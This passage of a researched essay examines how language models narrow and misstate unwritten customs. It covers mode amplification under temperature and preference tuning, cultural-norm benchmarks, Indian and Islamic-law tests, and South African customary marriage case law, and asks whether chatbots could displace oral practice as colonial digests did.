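A custom may pass every filter and still appear in a model's answers less often than its share of the corpus would suggest. In his Aeon essay, Dennison calls this "mode amplification", after "mode", the statistical term for the most frequent value in a set. In his example, 60% of the references to favourite foods in the training data are to pizza, 30% to pasta and 10% to biriyani. A model that answered in proportion would name biriyani about 10% of the time, but Dennison argues that real models name pizza too often and may leave out biriyani altogether.

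One possible cause is a setting called temperature, or T, which controls how varied a model's answers are. Suppose the model has learned a probability p_i for each possible answer i. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the new shares add up to 1:

p_i^(1/T) / sum of p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1 the shares stay as the model learned them. At T = 0.5 each share is squared, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total of 0.46 gives about 78%, 20% and 2%.

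| Temperature | Pizza (%) | Pasta (%) | Biriyani (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 33 | 19 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 94 | 6 | 0.1 |

The same arithmetic applies to statements about custom. Suppose 60% of the relevant passages in a corpus state the legal ban on uncle-niece marriage, 30% mention the exception for custom and 10% describe a family that practises such marriages. A model that had learned these shares and gave one kind of statement per answer would describe such a family 10 times in 100 at T = 1, but only about twice at T = 0.5. In practice, software applies the formula to one token at a time, so its effect on a long answer is harder to calculate.

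Dennison's explanation that the amplification comes from the way models learn to predict the next token is too loose. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that predicts exactly those shares has an average penalty of 0.90 (using natural logarithms), while one that predicts 78%, 20% and 2% has an average penalty of 1.02. Training lowers the penalty, so it pushes the model towards the true shares and away from exaggeration.

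Models do not always reach that ideal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on artificial languages whose true probabilities the researchers knew. Under some conditions, the models' output was less varied than the language itself, even without preference tuning. A model that learns next-word prediction imperfectly can therefore amplify common patterns, although the training objective does not require it to.

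Later training seems to have a larger effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models trained to follow instructions. When asked to choose at random among equally likely options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some tasks, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as an alternative, too large a gap for any permitted temperature setting to close. A comparison with base models, which have had only pretraining, suggested that the later training was the cause. *Sample What You Say* (2026) summarises further evidence that the range of outputs narrows more at every stage after pretraining.

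The same models could describe the requested distribution correctly, even though they could not draw from it. A user asking about custom can therefore ask how families differ instead of asking for the rule. A single long answer can also avoid the 60/30/10 problem by mentioning a majority practice and two exceptions. The risk is greatest when thousands of people each ask for a short answer and receive the same one. A study of caste in model-written stories, covered in the next section, found similar amplification.

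### How preference tuning rewards typical answers

Preference tuning can have the same effect as a low temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar wording even when it is no more correct. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

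Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical an answer's wording was by the probability a base model assigned to the text. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and this result held with two different base models.

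The study does not prove that raters preferred typical wording because it was familiar. Typical wording may also be clearer or better organised, which is a fair reason to find an answer helpful. Whatever the raters' reasons, tuning on their preferences would make typical answers more likely.

*Verbalized Sampling* works out the effect of typicality bias in a simplified model of preference tuning. The reward for an answer is its true merit plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so α measures the strength of the bias. Tuning maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal merit, the best solution raises each base probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, then rescales them to add up to 1.

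This is the temperature formula with γ in place of 1/T. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and tuning turns 60/30/10 into 78/20/2 even at a temperature of 1. If the operator also sets the temperature to 0.5, the combined exponent is 4, and the last answer falls to about 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, since α and β differ between systems.

The result depends on the answers having equal merit. A rater from rural Karnataka might mark down an answer that stated only the legal ban, and the lower score could outweigh the typicality bias. A rater who had never heard of the custom might consider the ban and the exception equally good answers, and would then choose the more familiar one. Raters' knowledge of the community could therefore matter as much as their general preference for typical text, though HelpSteer was not designed to test questions about custom.

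*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the narrowing to the standard form of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the base model, arguing that this form makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. The two explanations are compatible, since biased ratings and an unsuitable penalty could both reduce variety.

Some narrowing may have nothing to do with tuning. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared methods of predicting people's answers to surveys. Language models' predictions had between 67% and 85% of the variance of the real answers, while those of a random forest, an older statistical method that involves no preference tuning, had 72%. Removing the language models' safety alignment lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for one model and 2.3 for another, and barely changed it for a third. That removal does not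 undo all preference tuning, but these results make it hard to attribute every narrow answer to tuning.

The choice of answers that raters see can matter even more than the raters' own bias. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examined candidate answers from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most expressed what values researchers call self-expression, which emphasises personal choice and tolerance, and few expressed traditional values. Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so if all four tell a young woman to marry whomever she likes, a rater who thinks she should first consult her mother's brother cannot choose an answer that reflects that view.

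Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no new training. The user asks the model for several answers, each with an estimated probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and more capable models benefited more. A user could ask for five ways in which families in Karnataka decide whom a daughter may marry. The model might then describe customs that it would otherwise leave out, but only if the filters had left some account of them in the training data.

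## What tests show about models' knowledge of norms and customs

Filtering and tuning are reasons to expect a finished model to miss much of what people do not write down. Researchers can test this by asking models about norms and comparing the answers with a survey, a census or a set of law books. The choice of comparison matters because misquoting a law book is a different fault from misjudging what neighbours will accept.

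### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The broadest test covers behaviour that laws rarely mention. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey placed 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, kissing and reading a newspaper, in 10 situations each, making 150 scenarios. People rated how appropriate each one was from -2.5 to +2.5.

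The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every scenario and society, the researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average rating that people there would give. They explored the GPT-5 results first, then registered two predictions before querying the other three models. Both predictions held for all three.

The first prediction was that models would make societies look too similar. The standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies was on average 43% to 49% of the standard deviation in the survey. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so they were not simply favoring middling numbers.

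The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the survey averages across societies. The mean correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies. Correcting for random error in the survey and in the models' answers raised the range only to 0.26–0.40.

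The models did comparatively well on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. The survey had also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would say was wrong with it. The second prediction was that models would do better on behaviour that people considered vulgar than on behaviour they considered inconsiderate or senseless. Across the 15 behaviours, the correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was 0.88.

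Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more explicitly in text. This would fit the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme measured. A travel guide may well warn visitors about kissing in public, but its author has little reason to explain where people may read a newspaper. Alternatively, a model might guess a society's attitude to kissing from how religious the society is, without having learned anything specific about kissing there. Fifteen behaviours are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

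Prompting in the local language helped a little. In a smaller test of 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the mean correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and recovered 22% to 69% of the missing spread. But whether prompted in English or Arabic, none of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had used the same Arabic questionnaire.

When a prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. Americans' own survey ratings matched these default ratings less closely, ranking between 4th and 24th out of 90, depending on the model.

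### Evidence that cuts the other way

Models are much better at estimating norms within one society. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of everyday norms in the United States in which models estimated the norms more accurately than most human participants. The 90-society survey did not ask people to compare societies, and most people would probably do badly at that too. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore a reason not to rely on a model to identify cultural differences, but it does not show that a typical person would do better.

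The apparent advantage of rich countries is also doubtful. Errors were smaller in societies with higher scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy (correlations from -0.52 to -0.77). But more developed societies also tended to have norms closer to the world average, and their ratings differed more from one scenario to another. When the researchers allowed for these two traits, most of the link disappeared, and in some analyses all of it did. The models may not have had better knowledge of rich countries, whose norms may simply have been easier to predict.

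The test also does not show why the estimates were so similar. The models may lack information about particular societies, have information that the prompt did not bring out, or be bad at converting what they know into a number.

All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable on average than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. This could be due to training on written rules, which are often stricter than conduct, to preference tuning that rewards caution, or to a young and permissive sample. The respondents had a mean age of 28, and on average 70% of each society's sample were students.

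The student sample does not seem to explain the weak correlations. Students' ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Answers to three questions about values in the same survey also matched nationally representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85.

Even a perfectly representative survey would not record oral normative practice. Respondents filled in a questionnaire without hearing anyone disagree. The scenarios also left out the details people argue about, such as who kissed whom, which relatives were watching and whether anyone had objected before. When the Tiv judges decided whether Dagba could keep his wife, they considered his presents, her wishes and the price of his bicycle.

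An average also hides disagreement. If half of a society rates a behaviour +2 and the other half rates it -2, the average is 0, the same as in a society where nobody cares. A national average hides local differences too. A model could match India's average on every scenario and still be unable to predict what people expect in a particular village near Mysore.

### Stories about births, weddings and deaths in India

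Stories can show more of what a model treats as normal. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an older model from 2023, write 7,200 stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. Half of the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers then compared the castes and religions in the stories with those of each state's population.

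The study used the Indian government's caste categories. Three of them cover disadvantaged groups that qualify for affirmative action, and everyone else belongs to the "General" castes. With a plain prompt, General castes appeared far too often. In stories about births, their share was 54 percentage points above their share of the population in Uttar Pradesh and 34 points above it in Odisha. In stories about deaths, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were also over-represented in every state and for every ritual.

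Seth and colleagues then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This had inconsistent effects on caste representation. In Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another birth story pushed the General castes below their share of the population, while in the other two states they remained over-represented. Hindus were still over-represented in every state except Odisha, where more of the stories described tribal rituals.

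The added variety in Odisha was often superficial, as the stories tended to call people "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the most invented names. The researchers could not find about 18% of the caste names there in government lists or on the web, and 96 stories included a ritual that does not exist.

Marriage between castes is still taboo in many Indian families, but in the wedding stories the model wrote about it far more often than it happens. Seth and colleagues suspected that the model was choosing the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. If p_i is the share of group i, the chance that two independent choices fall in different groups is the sum of p_i(1 - p_i). For example, with three groups that make up 25%, 50% and 25% of the population, that chance is 62.5%. The rates in the stories were largely consistent with this explanation.

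A story generator can therefore include a plausible range of castes and still omit the rule about who marries whom. Many of the wedding stories celebrated couples who overcame social barriers, a theme that owes more to modern fiction and journalism than to scripture. A simple account of written-source bias does not explain this. The old Sanskrit lawbooks favour marriage within the caste, as many families do, so a model that repeated the lawbooks would have shown too many such marriages.

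Seth and colleagues conclude that the model has a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which a small lead in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output. They argue that a lack of data cannot explain why Muslims hardly appear, because a great deal of digitised text about Indian Muslims exists. Low temperature and preference tuning could produce such an effect, as the formula in the previous section shows. But the researchers had no access to the training corpus, and they could not work out from a census how large the lead was there. They therefore have strong evidence of the skew but only suggestive evidence of amplification.

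### Newer tests of Indian stories

In *TALES*, a larger 2026 study by Bhagat and colleagues, 108 people from 71 Indian regions checked 540 model-written stories in 14 languages, according to Rathore's summary. They found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and errors were more common in languages with little data and for less prominent regions.

Bhagat and colleagues also turned the cultural content into direct questions. Models answered about 77% of these correctly in English and about 60% in Indian languages, while the strongest model reached 86% and 74%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that models fail to apply what they have learned. A model may correctly answer a question about which relative ties the thread at a wedding but get the same detail wrong in a story.

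Rathore also describes a study in which Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all the stories had the same plot, in which someone settles a minor quarrel in a small community by reconnecting with tradition. Readers of such stories would not learn that people argue about what tradition requires, as the Tswana did over Mmatlhong's field. GPT-4o-mini was small even for its time, so the finding may not apply to current models.

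Rathore's own experiment used more specific material and found that prompts in Indian languages brought stories no closer to local tradition. The three traditions tested were classical Tamil poetry, Bengali folk tales and the epic of Pabuji. Performer-priests in rural Rajasthan sing the epic, about a hero who vows to protect cattle, in front of a painted scroll. Claude Sonnet and Gemini each wrote 27 short pieces. A separate program converted each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to authentic passages.

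The pieces for each of the three traditions were closer to that tradition than to the other two, so the models were not writing one generic Indian story. Prompting in regional languages reduced similarity least for the Tamil poetry, by 0.11 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The way Rathore measured similarity may have caused much of this drop. The authentic passages were English translations, and the program that compared the texts was trained mostly on English and other languages with plenty of available text. A Hindi story about Pabuji could therefore score badly because it was in Hindi, a problem Rathore acknowledges. The sample was also small, with 10 to 21 authentic passages for each tradition. The survey test, in which using local languages helped slightly, is better evidence about the effect of language because its models answered in numbers, which needed no translation.

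A high score would not have proved much either. The English prompts for Pabuji named him and his region, as the authentic passages did, and shared names alone can make two texts look similar. A comparison with a printed translation also cannot show whether a model's version would satisfy an audience that has heard the epic sung all night.

### Islamic law: tests scored against books

Tests on religious law check more directly whether models know the texts they supposedly favour. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 test items drawn from 38 legal works, which span seven schools of Islamic law and 1,200 years. The tasks range from naming a book's author to applying an old ruling to a new case by analogy.

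The best of nine models answered about 68% of the items correctly and invented material in 21% of its answers. Several models got fewer than 35% right. The models struggled most with tasks that required exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions of a valid contract. They did better on some tasks that human experts find harder, apparently because a fluent general argument could earn marks without precise knowledge.

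This complicates the case for written-source bias. A model can lean towards written law and still get it wrong, in which case a user gets neither the community's practice nor the written rule. Six of the nine models also answered as if a false premise in the question were true more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. Someone who asks "Since our custom is forbidden in Islam, how should we stop it?" might therefore be told that it is forbidden whether or not the texts forbid it.

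Some bodies of text seem to be better represented in training data than others. Elmahjub and colleagues describe an earlier test, *FiqhQA*, in which GPT-4o got 56% right for the Hanafi school but 37% for the Maliki school, which predominates in North and West Africa. They think this is probably because training data leans towards certain websites of religious rulings. GPT-4o also did better in English (46%) than in Arabic (28%), although Arabic is the language of the classical sources.

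Elmahjub and colleagues recommend training models on many more legal texts, including codified compendia. This should raise scores on a test whose answers come from books. It would not help a model learn how Muslims in a particular town divide an inheritance, and it might lead the model to present the books' rules more confidently as the town's practice.

Written sources often disagree. Ahmad (2026) explains in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that Islamic scholars treat disagreement between jurists as a normal result of careful interpretation, and usually explain which school a ruling belongs to and how certain it is. Ahmad warns that most chatbots give a single fluent answer, which can make a disputed opinion look like a consensus. A model can thus misrepresent a written tradition, much as it can an oral one, by leaving out the disagreement.

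### An assistant limited to approved texts

Ansari, an Islamic assistant that anyone can use without an account, is an extreme case of reliance on texts. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. A language model searches the Quran, collections of the Prophet's reported sayings, an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages and a work of commentary, and may make religious claims based only on what it finds. Ansari has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023.

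Ansari's developers wanted to stop models from making up scripture. They report that as late as mid-2025, ChatGPT told users it was preferable to wash the knees before prayer, which no verse, saying of the Prophet or school of law recommends. Restricting the sources makes such inventions easier to catch. On *IslamicLegalBench*, Ansari answered 64.5% of items correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5, but it challenged 96% of false premises, compared with 82% for GPT-5.

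In a sample of 10,000 conversations with Ansari, an assistant that relies on texts, Kadous and colleagues found that questions about what to do were comparable in number to questions about what texts mean. Users asked whether they could eat food from a shared platter, or how to motivate a teenager who had stopped praying. An aunt or a local imam might answer the second question from experience with other teenagers, while Ansari has to look for a passage.

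Many of Ansari's users presumably want that. Someone who asks what Islam requires wants the religious rule, and may think local practice is wrong. But some questions could be about either religious rules or local practice. A member of the Mapilla community of Malabar who asks "How do we divide my grandmother's house?" might mean under Islamic law or by the family's customs, and Ansari has no source for the customs.

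Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that a religious community forms people's moral judgement through centuries of shared practice, and that the underlying model was formed without such a community. Their written instructions to the model only partly make up for this. The instructions tell it to present the main positions fairly when scholars disagree, but in a separate test its answers leaned towards the Shafi'i school.

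### Whose law does the model assume?

All of these tests named the society or the legal tradition, which real users often don't do. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tested how models respond when a question doesn't name a country. Its 60 prompts were short phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Mandarin. Seven models answered them under three sets of instructions, and an annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

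When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese ones. With looser instructions, answers in English were often general or compared several countries. Requiring a single answer can therefore turn a cautious reply into one that uses the wrong country's rules.

The audit covered taxes, pensions and other matters that states regulate, and its labels recorded only a country or region. An answer that followed a chiefdom's custom would have received the same label as one that quoted a national statute. The audit therefore cannot show how often models assume state law when a user means custom, though researchers could adapt its method by adding a label for custom.

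Identifying the country would not always be enough to determine which customs apply. Madala Mkabi, a South African widower whose marriage ended up in court, was Swati, and his wife was Shangaan. He testified that he did not know her people's customs. A chatbot that correctly identified South Africa would still have had to work out which community's rules applied, or whether the two families had agreed on rules of their own.

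### A marriage without a handing over

None of these tests checks a model's answers about unwritten customary law against a community's actual practice. The closest is *MizanQA*, a set of about 1,700 multiple-choice questions that Elmahjub and colleagues list among earlier work. It covers Moroccan law, including some customary elements, but its questions come from legal exams, so it tests official customary law. Chhikara and colleagues asked five models a question about uncle-niece marriage, a living custom, but this covered only one custom, and the exception for custom is written into the statute.

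South African marriage law shows what a proper test would involve, and it affects many families. *Customarily Married Couples Have Until 31 August to Regularise Unregistered Unions* (allAfrica, August 2026) reported that many couples had never registered their customary marriages. An official said that the department often has to deal with such marriages after one spouse has died, and that families usually contest them.

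The Recognition of Customary Marriages Act of 1998 requires both spouses to be over 18 and to consent to a customary marriage, and the marriage must be "negotiated and entered into or celebrated in accordance with customary law". The Act does not list what customary law requires. Two high court judgments, from 2010 and 2014, treated the formal handing over of the bride to the groom's family as essential. According to Sibisi (2021), the Supreme Court of Appeal also called it indispensable in *Moropane v Southon* (2014).

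Mr Mkabi's case reached the same court, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, five years later. According to *Mbungela & another v Mkabi & others* (2019), his family's representatives agreed with the family of Ntombi Mbungela in April 2010 on lobola of R12,000 and a live cow. He paid R9,000 that day, with gifts that included a suit, a blanket and two snuff boxes, and later delivered the cow. Ms Mbungela went back to him the following week. The couple later married in her church, and each family sent relatives to the other's funerals, but her family never handed her over.

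After she died, her elder brother denied that she and Mr Mkabi had been married. He said he had told Mr Mkabi that the marriage would be complete only after full payment and a handing over. Mr Mkabi said that nobody had mentioned a handing over, and the trial court believed him. The brother and the dead woman's daughter weakened their own case when they testified. The daughter called Mr Mkabi "my mom's husband", and the brother recalled telling him that "his wife has passed away".

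The appeal court upheld the marriage. It reasoned that handing over the bride introduces her to her new family and marks the start of the marriage, and that these families had waived it. No expert on custom had testified, but the court did not consider this a problem because people who lived by the custom had given direct evidence. It noted earlier warnings against relying unquestioningly on textbooks, case law and expert opinion.

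The judgment nevertheless quotes at length from textbooks that support flexibility. In one, T. W. Bennett describes how families shortened weddings because of poverty or haste. In another, J. C. Bekker observes that the handing over need not be a formal ceremony. The strict rule is therefore only part of the written record. A model that had learned evenly from the judgments and the textbooks would have been exposed to both versions.

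In the later Tsambo case, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa treated the aunts' public welcome of the bride as a handing over in itself. The lower court had gone further and declared the whole custom of handing over the bride unconstitutional. Osman (2025) notes that no high court had done this to a customary rule before. The appeal court found no basis for the declaration, because neither side had asked for it or argued the point. A chatbot trained on reports of the lower court's ruling might still describe the custom as unconstitutional.

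Suppose that a widower in Mr Mkabi's position asks a chatbot whether he was married. It could answer in at least three ways.

| Answer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "No. The bride's family must formally hand her over." | Older judgments and summaries of custom | Out of date as a statement of the law |
| "Probably. Since 2019 the courts have accepted that families may waive the handing over." | The *Mbungela* judgment | Assumes a waiver without asking what the families agreed |
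| "What did the negotiators say about a handing over? Did her relatives treat you as an in-law? What do families in her community usually expect?" | What these families did and what their community expects | Needs facts that the user may not have or may misreport |

The first two answers are based on texts, although the second states the law much better. The third is based on practice, because the outcome depends on how people acted and what they held one another to. This is close to how the court reasoned, so a model can learn from a text to consider practice, but it cannot learn from the judgment what Shangaan families in Bushbuckridge, where the lobola talks took place, expect today.

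A practice-based answer can be the stricter one. If the negotiators had plainly told Mr Mkabi there would be no marriage until the handing over, the third answer might well be no. The court's summary of its reasons notes that the families had set no such condition. Relatives may also refuse to treat a woman as a wife when a court would recognise her as one. Sibisi objects that the appeal court's recent decisions have indirectly reversed the position, on which scholars agree, that lobola alone does not make a marriage.

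A tester could therefore give a model two versions of a story, one in which the negotiators insist on a handing over and one in which nobody mentions it. A model that gave the same firm answer to both would be repeating a rule. The tester would have to change the names and details, since the judgment is online and might be in the model's training data. People from the community would also have to judge both versions, preferably by discussing them together, and the scoring would have to allow for cases on which they could not agree.

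## Whether AI answers could displace oral practice

A chatbot can misdescribe a custom without displacing it. Suppose one tells a family in Bushbuckridge that a marriage always needs a formal handing over of the bride. The answer leaves out that families may waive the ceremony, but the practice of waiving it survives as long as negotiators keep doing so. That practice would disappear if a generation of negotiators came to believe that they could not waive the ceremony.

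A custom can also decline when AI describes it accurately. People learn oral norms partly by attending hearings and asking relatives. If they instead asked a chatbot that always answered correctly, they would miss the arguments through which a community teaches and changes its norms.

Research on "cultural erasure" in AI mostly measures how models misdescribe cultures. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues divide erasure into omission, when a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, when it appears as a caricature. They had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Only 21% of the descriptions of African cities mentioned culture, a significantly smaller share than for cities in Europe or the Americas. In a separate test of 280 travel recommendations, no city in West, Central or East Africa appeared. The study measured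 only the model's output and did not check whether that output had changed anything in places such as Lagos or Nairobi.

### Four ways in which texts displaced custom

Colonial texts misdescribed custom, and courts enforced those texts. Later judges repeated the rulings, litigants had reason to argue in the texts' terms, and the people who had interpreted custom lost their standing.

| Means | In colonial courts | With chatbots |
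|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | A ruling could take away land or defeat a widow's claim | An answer binds nobody unless a person with authority adopts it |
| Precedent | Judges followed earlier rulings, including mistaken ones | One answer does not bind the next, but models trained on similar text may repeat the same error |
| Restated claims | A party could cite a page more easily than prove a usage | Users can have a chatbot turn a grievance into a legal claim |
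| Interpreters | The government dismissed the pandits and maulavis in 1864 | People may choose to consult a chatbot instead of an elder or priest |

The biggest difference between AI answers and court rulings is that AI answers are not enforced. A family that dislikes a chatbot's answer about inheritance can ignore it, but a family that lost before the Madras High Court could not ignore the ruling. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* describes a lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life over whether a chatbot can practise law. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool".

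Judges have started to use chatbots, though, and a judge can give an answer legal force. Mawson (2026) describes several South African cases in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, the judge asked ChatGPT to match a borrower's payments against the bank's ledger, checked the result and disclosed having done so. In an earlier case, a judge found that only two of the nine cases cited in an application existed. As an experiment, the judge entered one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which wrongly confirmed that the case was real. The judiciary's policy on AI was still a draft in October 2026.

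None of these cases depended on a question of custom, and there seems to be no documented case of a judge or official using a chatbot to establish what a custom requires. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this never happens, because a judge need not mention asking a chatbot a quick question about lobola, and most disputes over custom never lead to a published judgment. If a court did adopt a chatbot's version of a rule, later courts could cite the judgment without knowing where the rule came from. Precedent would then entrench the chatbot's answer, as it entrenched the pandits' readings of Manu.

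There is better evidence that people use AI to restate their claims. Hindustan Times' *People Are Using AI for Divorce Advice* (2026) reports a survey of 133 lawyers at Cordell & Cordell, a family-law firm. Eighty per cent said clients had sent them letters, draft pleadings or suggestions about strategy that the lawyers believed came from AI. The figure counts lawyers who had seen this at least once, so it does not show how many clients do it, and the lawyers may have misjudged some of the texts.

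The same habit could change a customary hearing more than a divorce court, where lawyers already argue from rules. If Mogorosi had used a chatbot to prepare his case over Mmatlhong's field, he would probably have opened with a rule about who may cut trees on purchased land, instead of telling a story as Tswana disputants usually do. He might well have left out the insults, which the headman dealt with first.

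The number of people who ask AI about custom is unknown. Whitehead (2026), in *Workplace Disputes Make Up 37% of Queries*, reports that 37% of queries to My AI Lawyer, a South African legal chatbot, were about workplace disputes. A count of queries about lobola and inheritance would be more useful here, and the company presumably has the records to produce one.

Religion offers the clearest examples of people turning from a human interpreter to a machine. The BBC's *People are using AI to talk to God* (2025) describes Vijay Meel, a 25-year-old student in Rajasthan who had consulted spiritual leaders before. After failing his banking exams, he asked GitaGPT, a chatbot based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. It advised him to concentrate on his actions and stop worrying about their results. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*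 reports that QuranGPT, a similar service launched by a student in Kolkata in 2023, crashed within seven hours because so many people tried it.

In WCCB Charlotte's *Need spiritual guidance?*, GitaGPT's founder, Vikas Sahu, says that many gurus want money and that people cannot talk to them as openly as to a chatbot. He also trusts GitaGPT because it rests on the word of God, which is close to William Jones's wish for a text that carried authority without the pandit. But Sahu's users come by choice, whereas Jones had a government behind him. Some of these users had already lost touch with their interpreters. The anthropologist Holly Walters told the BBC that people feel disconnected from community, elders and temples, and that talking to an AI about God is a way of reaching for belonging. In such cases the chatbot stands in for contact that people had already lost, although it may also make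 that loss easier to live with.

### What chatbots do that digests could not

Colonial law reached people mainly when a dispute went to court, whereas a family can consult a chatbot while still deciding what to bring to the negotiations. Dennison's essay in Aeon cites a study which found that Google users were less likely to click on search results when an AI summary appeared above them. Readers who stop at the summary miss the pages that disagree with it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that when a few models supply most of this information, the power to decide what circulates returns to a few institutions, as in the age of mass media.

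Consulting a chatbot is also private. In Molepolole, anyone present at a hearing could correct a party who misstated a norm. A young man who asks his phone how much respect he owes his father-in-law gets an answer that no relative hears, and he may not say later where he got it. This privacy can also help people, since a wife who wants to know whether she can leave her husband may be safer asking a chatbot than asking his uncle.

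The analogy with a digest is weaker because chatbot answers vary. Colebrooke's *Digest* gave every reader the same words, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on the language and wording of the question and on which side of the story the user tells. The Hindustan Times article warns that a person who describes one side of a family fight may get the answer they want. Two brothers could bring confident but opposite statements of custom to the same meeting. That might prolong quarrels or teach both families to distrust the chatbot, but it would not impose a single rule on them.

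Developers also replace their models every few months, so unlike a mistake in the *Code of Gentoo Laws*, which stayed in print, a model's mistake about uncle-niece marriage may disappear with the next release. It will last longer if somebody has already copied it into a school handout, a court filing or a web page.

### Writers who compare AI with colonialism

Many critics call AI a form of colonialism, but not all of them mean that texts displace custom. In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, Nick Couldry, co-author of *Data Grab*, objects that companies take data the way empires took land, assuming they are entitled to it. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin scholar at Queen's University in Canada, comes closer to the argument about norms when he warns that models' answers increasingly shape how people understand their own culture and what they consider legitimate. He adds that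 communities deliberately keep some knowledge private, so its absence from a model is not always a fault.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Hiroki Fukui tries to measure a colonial legacy in writing systems. Fukui proposes that empires reduced the number of people who used certain scripts, that these smaller populations put less text on the web, and that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, therefore handle those scripts badly. Text in the Limbu script of the eastern Himalayas needs about 32 times as many tokens per character as English, so it costs users more when a company charges by the token.

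The statistical support for the whole chain is weak, partly because only 45 scripts had enough text to compare. Fukui estimated the indirect effect of empire at 0.29, a result he calls suggestive. One method gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.756, and a more conservative one gave -0.044 to 0.667, which includes zero.

His other test is more relevant to what models say about unfamiliar cultures. He asked four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions, and in 75 of those cases the answer was that a script was used for religion. One example was Thaana, the Maldivian script, which was developed for administration. The error resembles Hastings's assumption that Indian law must be in sacred books.

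Fukui concedes that the religious category is debatable. Scribes copied Buddhist texts in the Manchu script, for instance, so a "yes" about Manchu is defensible. Without the religion questions, 97 shared errors remain, and 62 of them credit a script with a feature it lacks. The study did not ask about norms, and its evidence concerns how the written record became skewed, not whether chatbots' answers now change what people do.

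The comparison with colonial courts is weakest on compulsion. An Indian widow sued by her in-laws had to answer in the court's terms, while a chatbot user can close the app. But somebody who never uses a chatbot may still be subject to decisions by an official, employer or magistrate who does. The more those decisions rely on AI, the better the comparison fits.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

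A custom could also fade without anyone being forced to give it up, because people can get answers more easily from another source. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates how this might happen to knowledge in general. It defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for.

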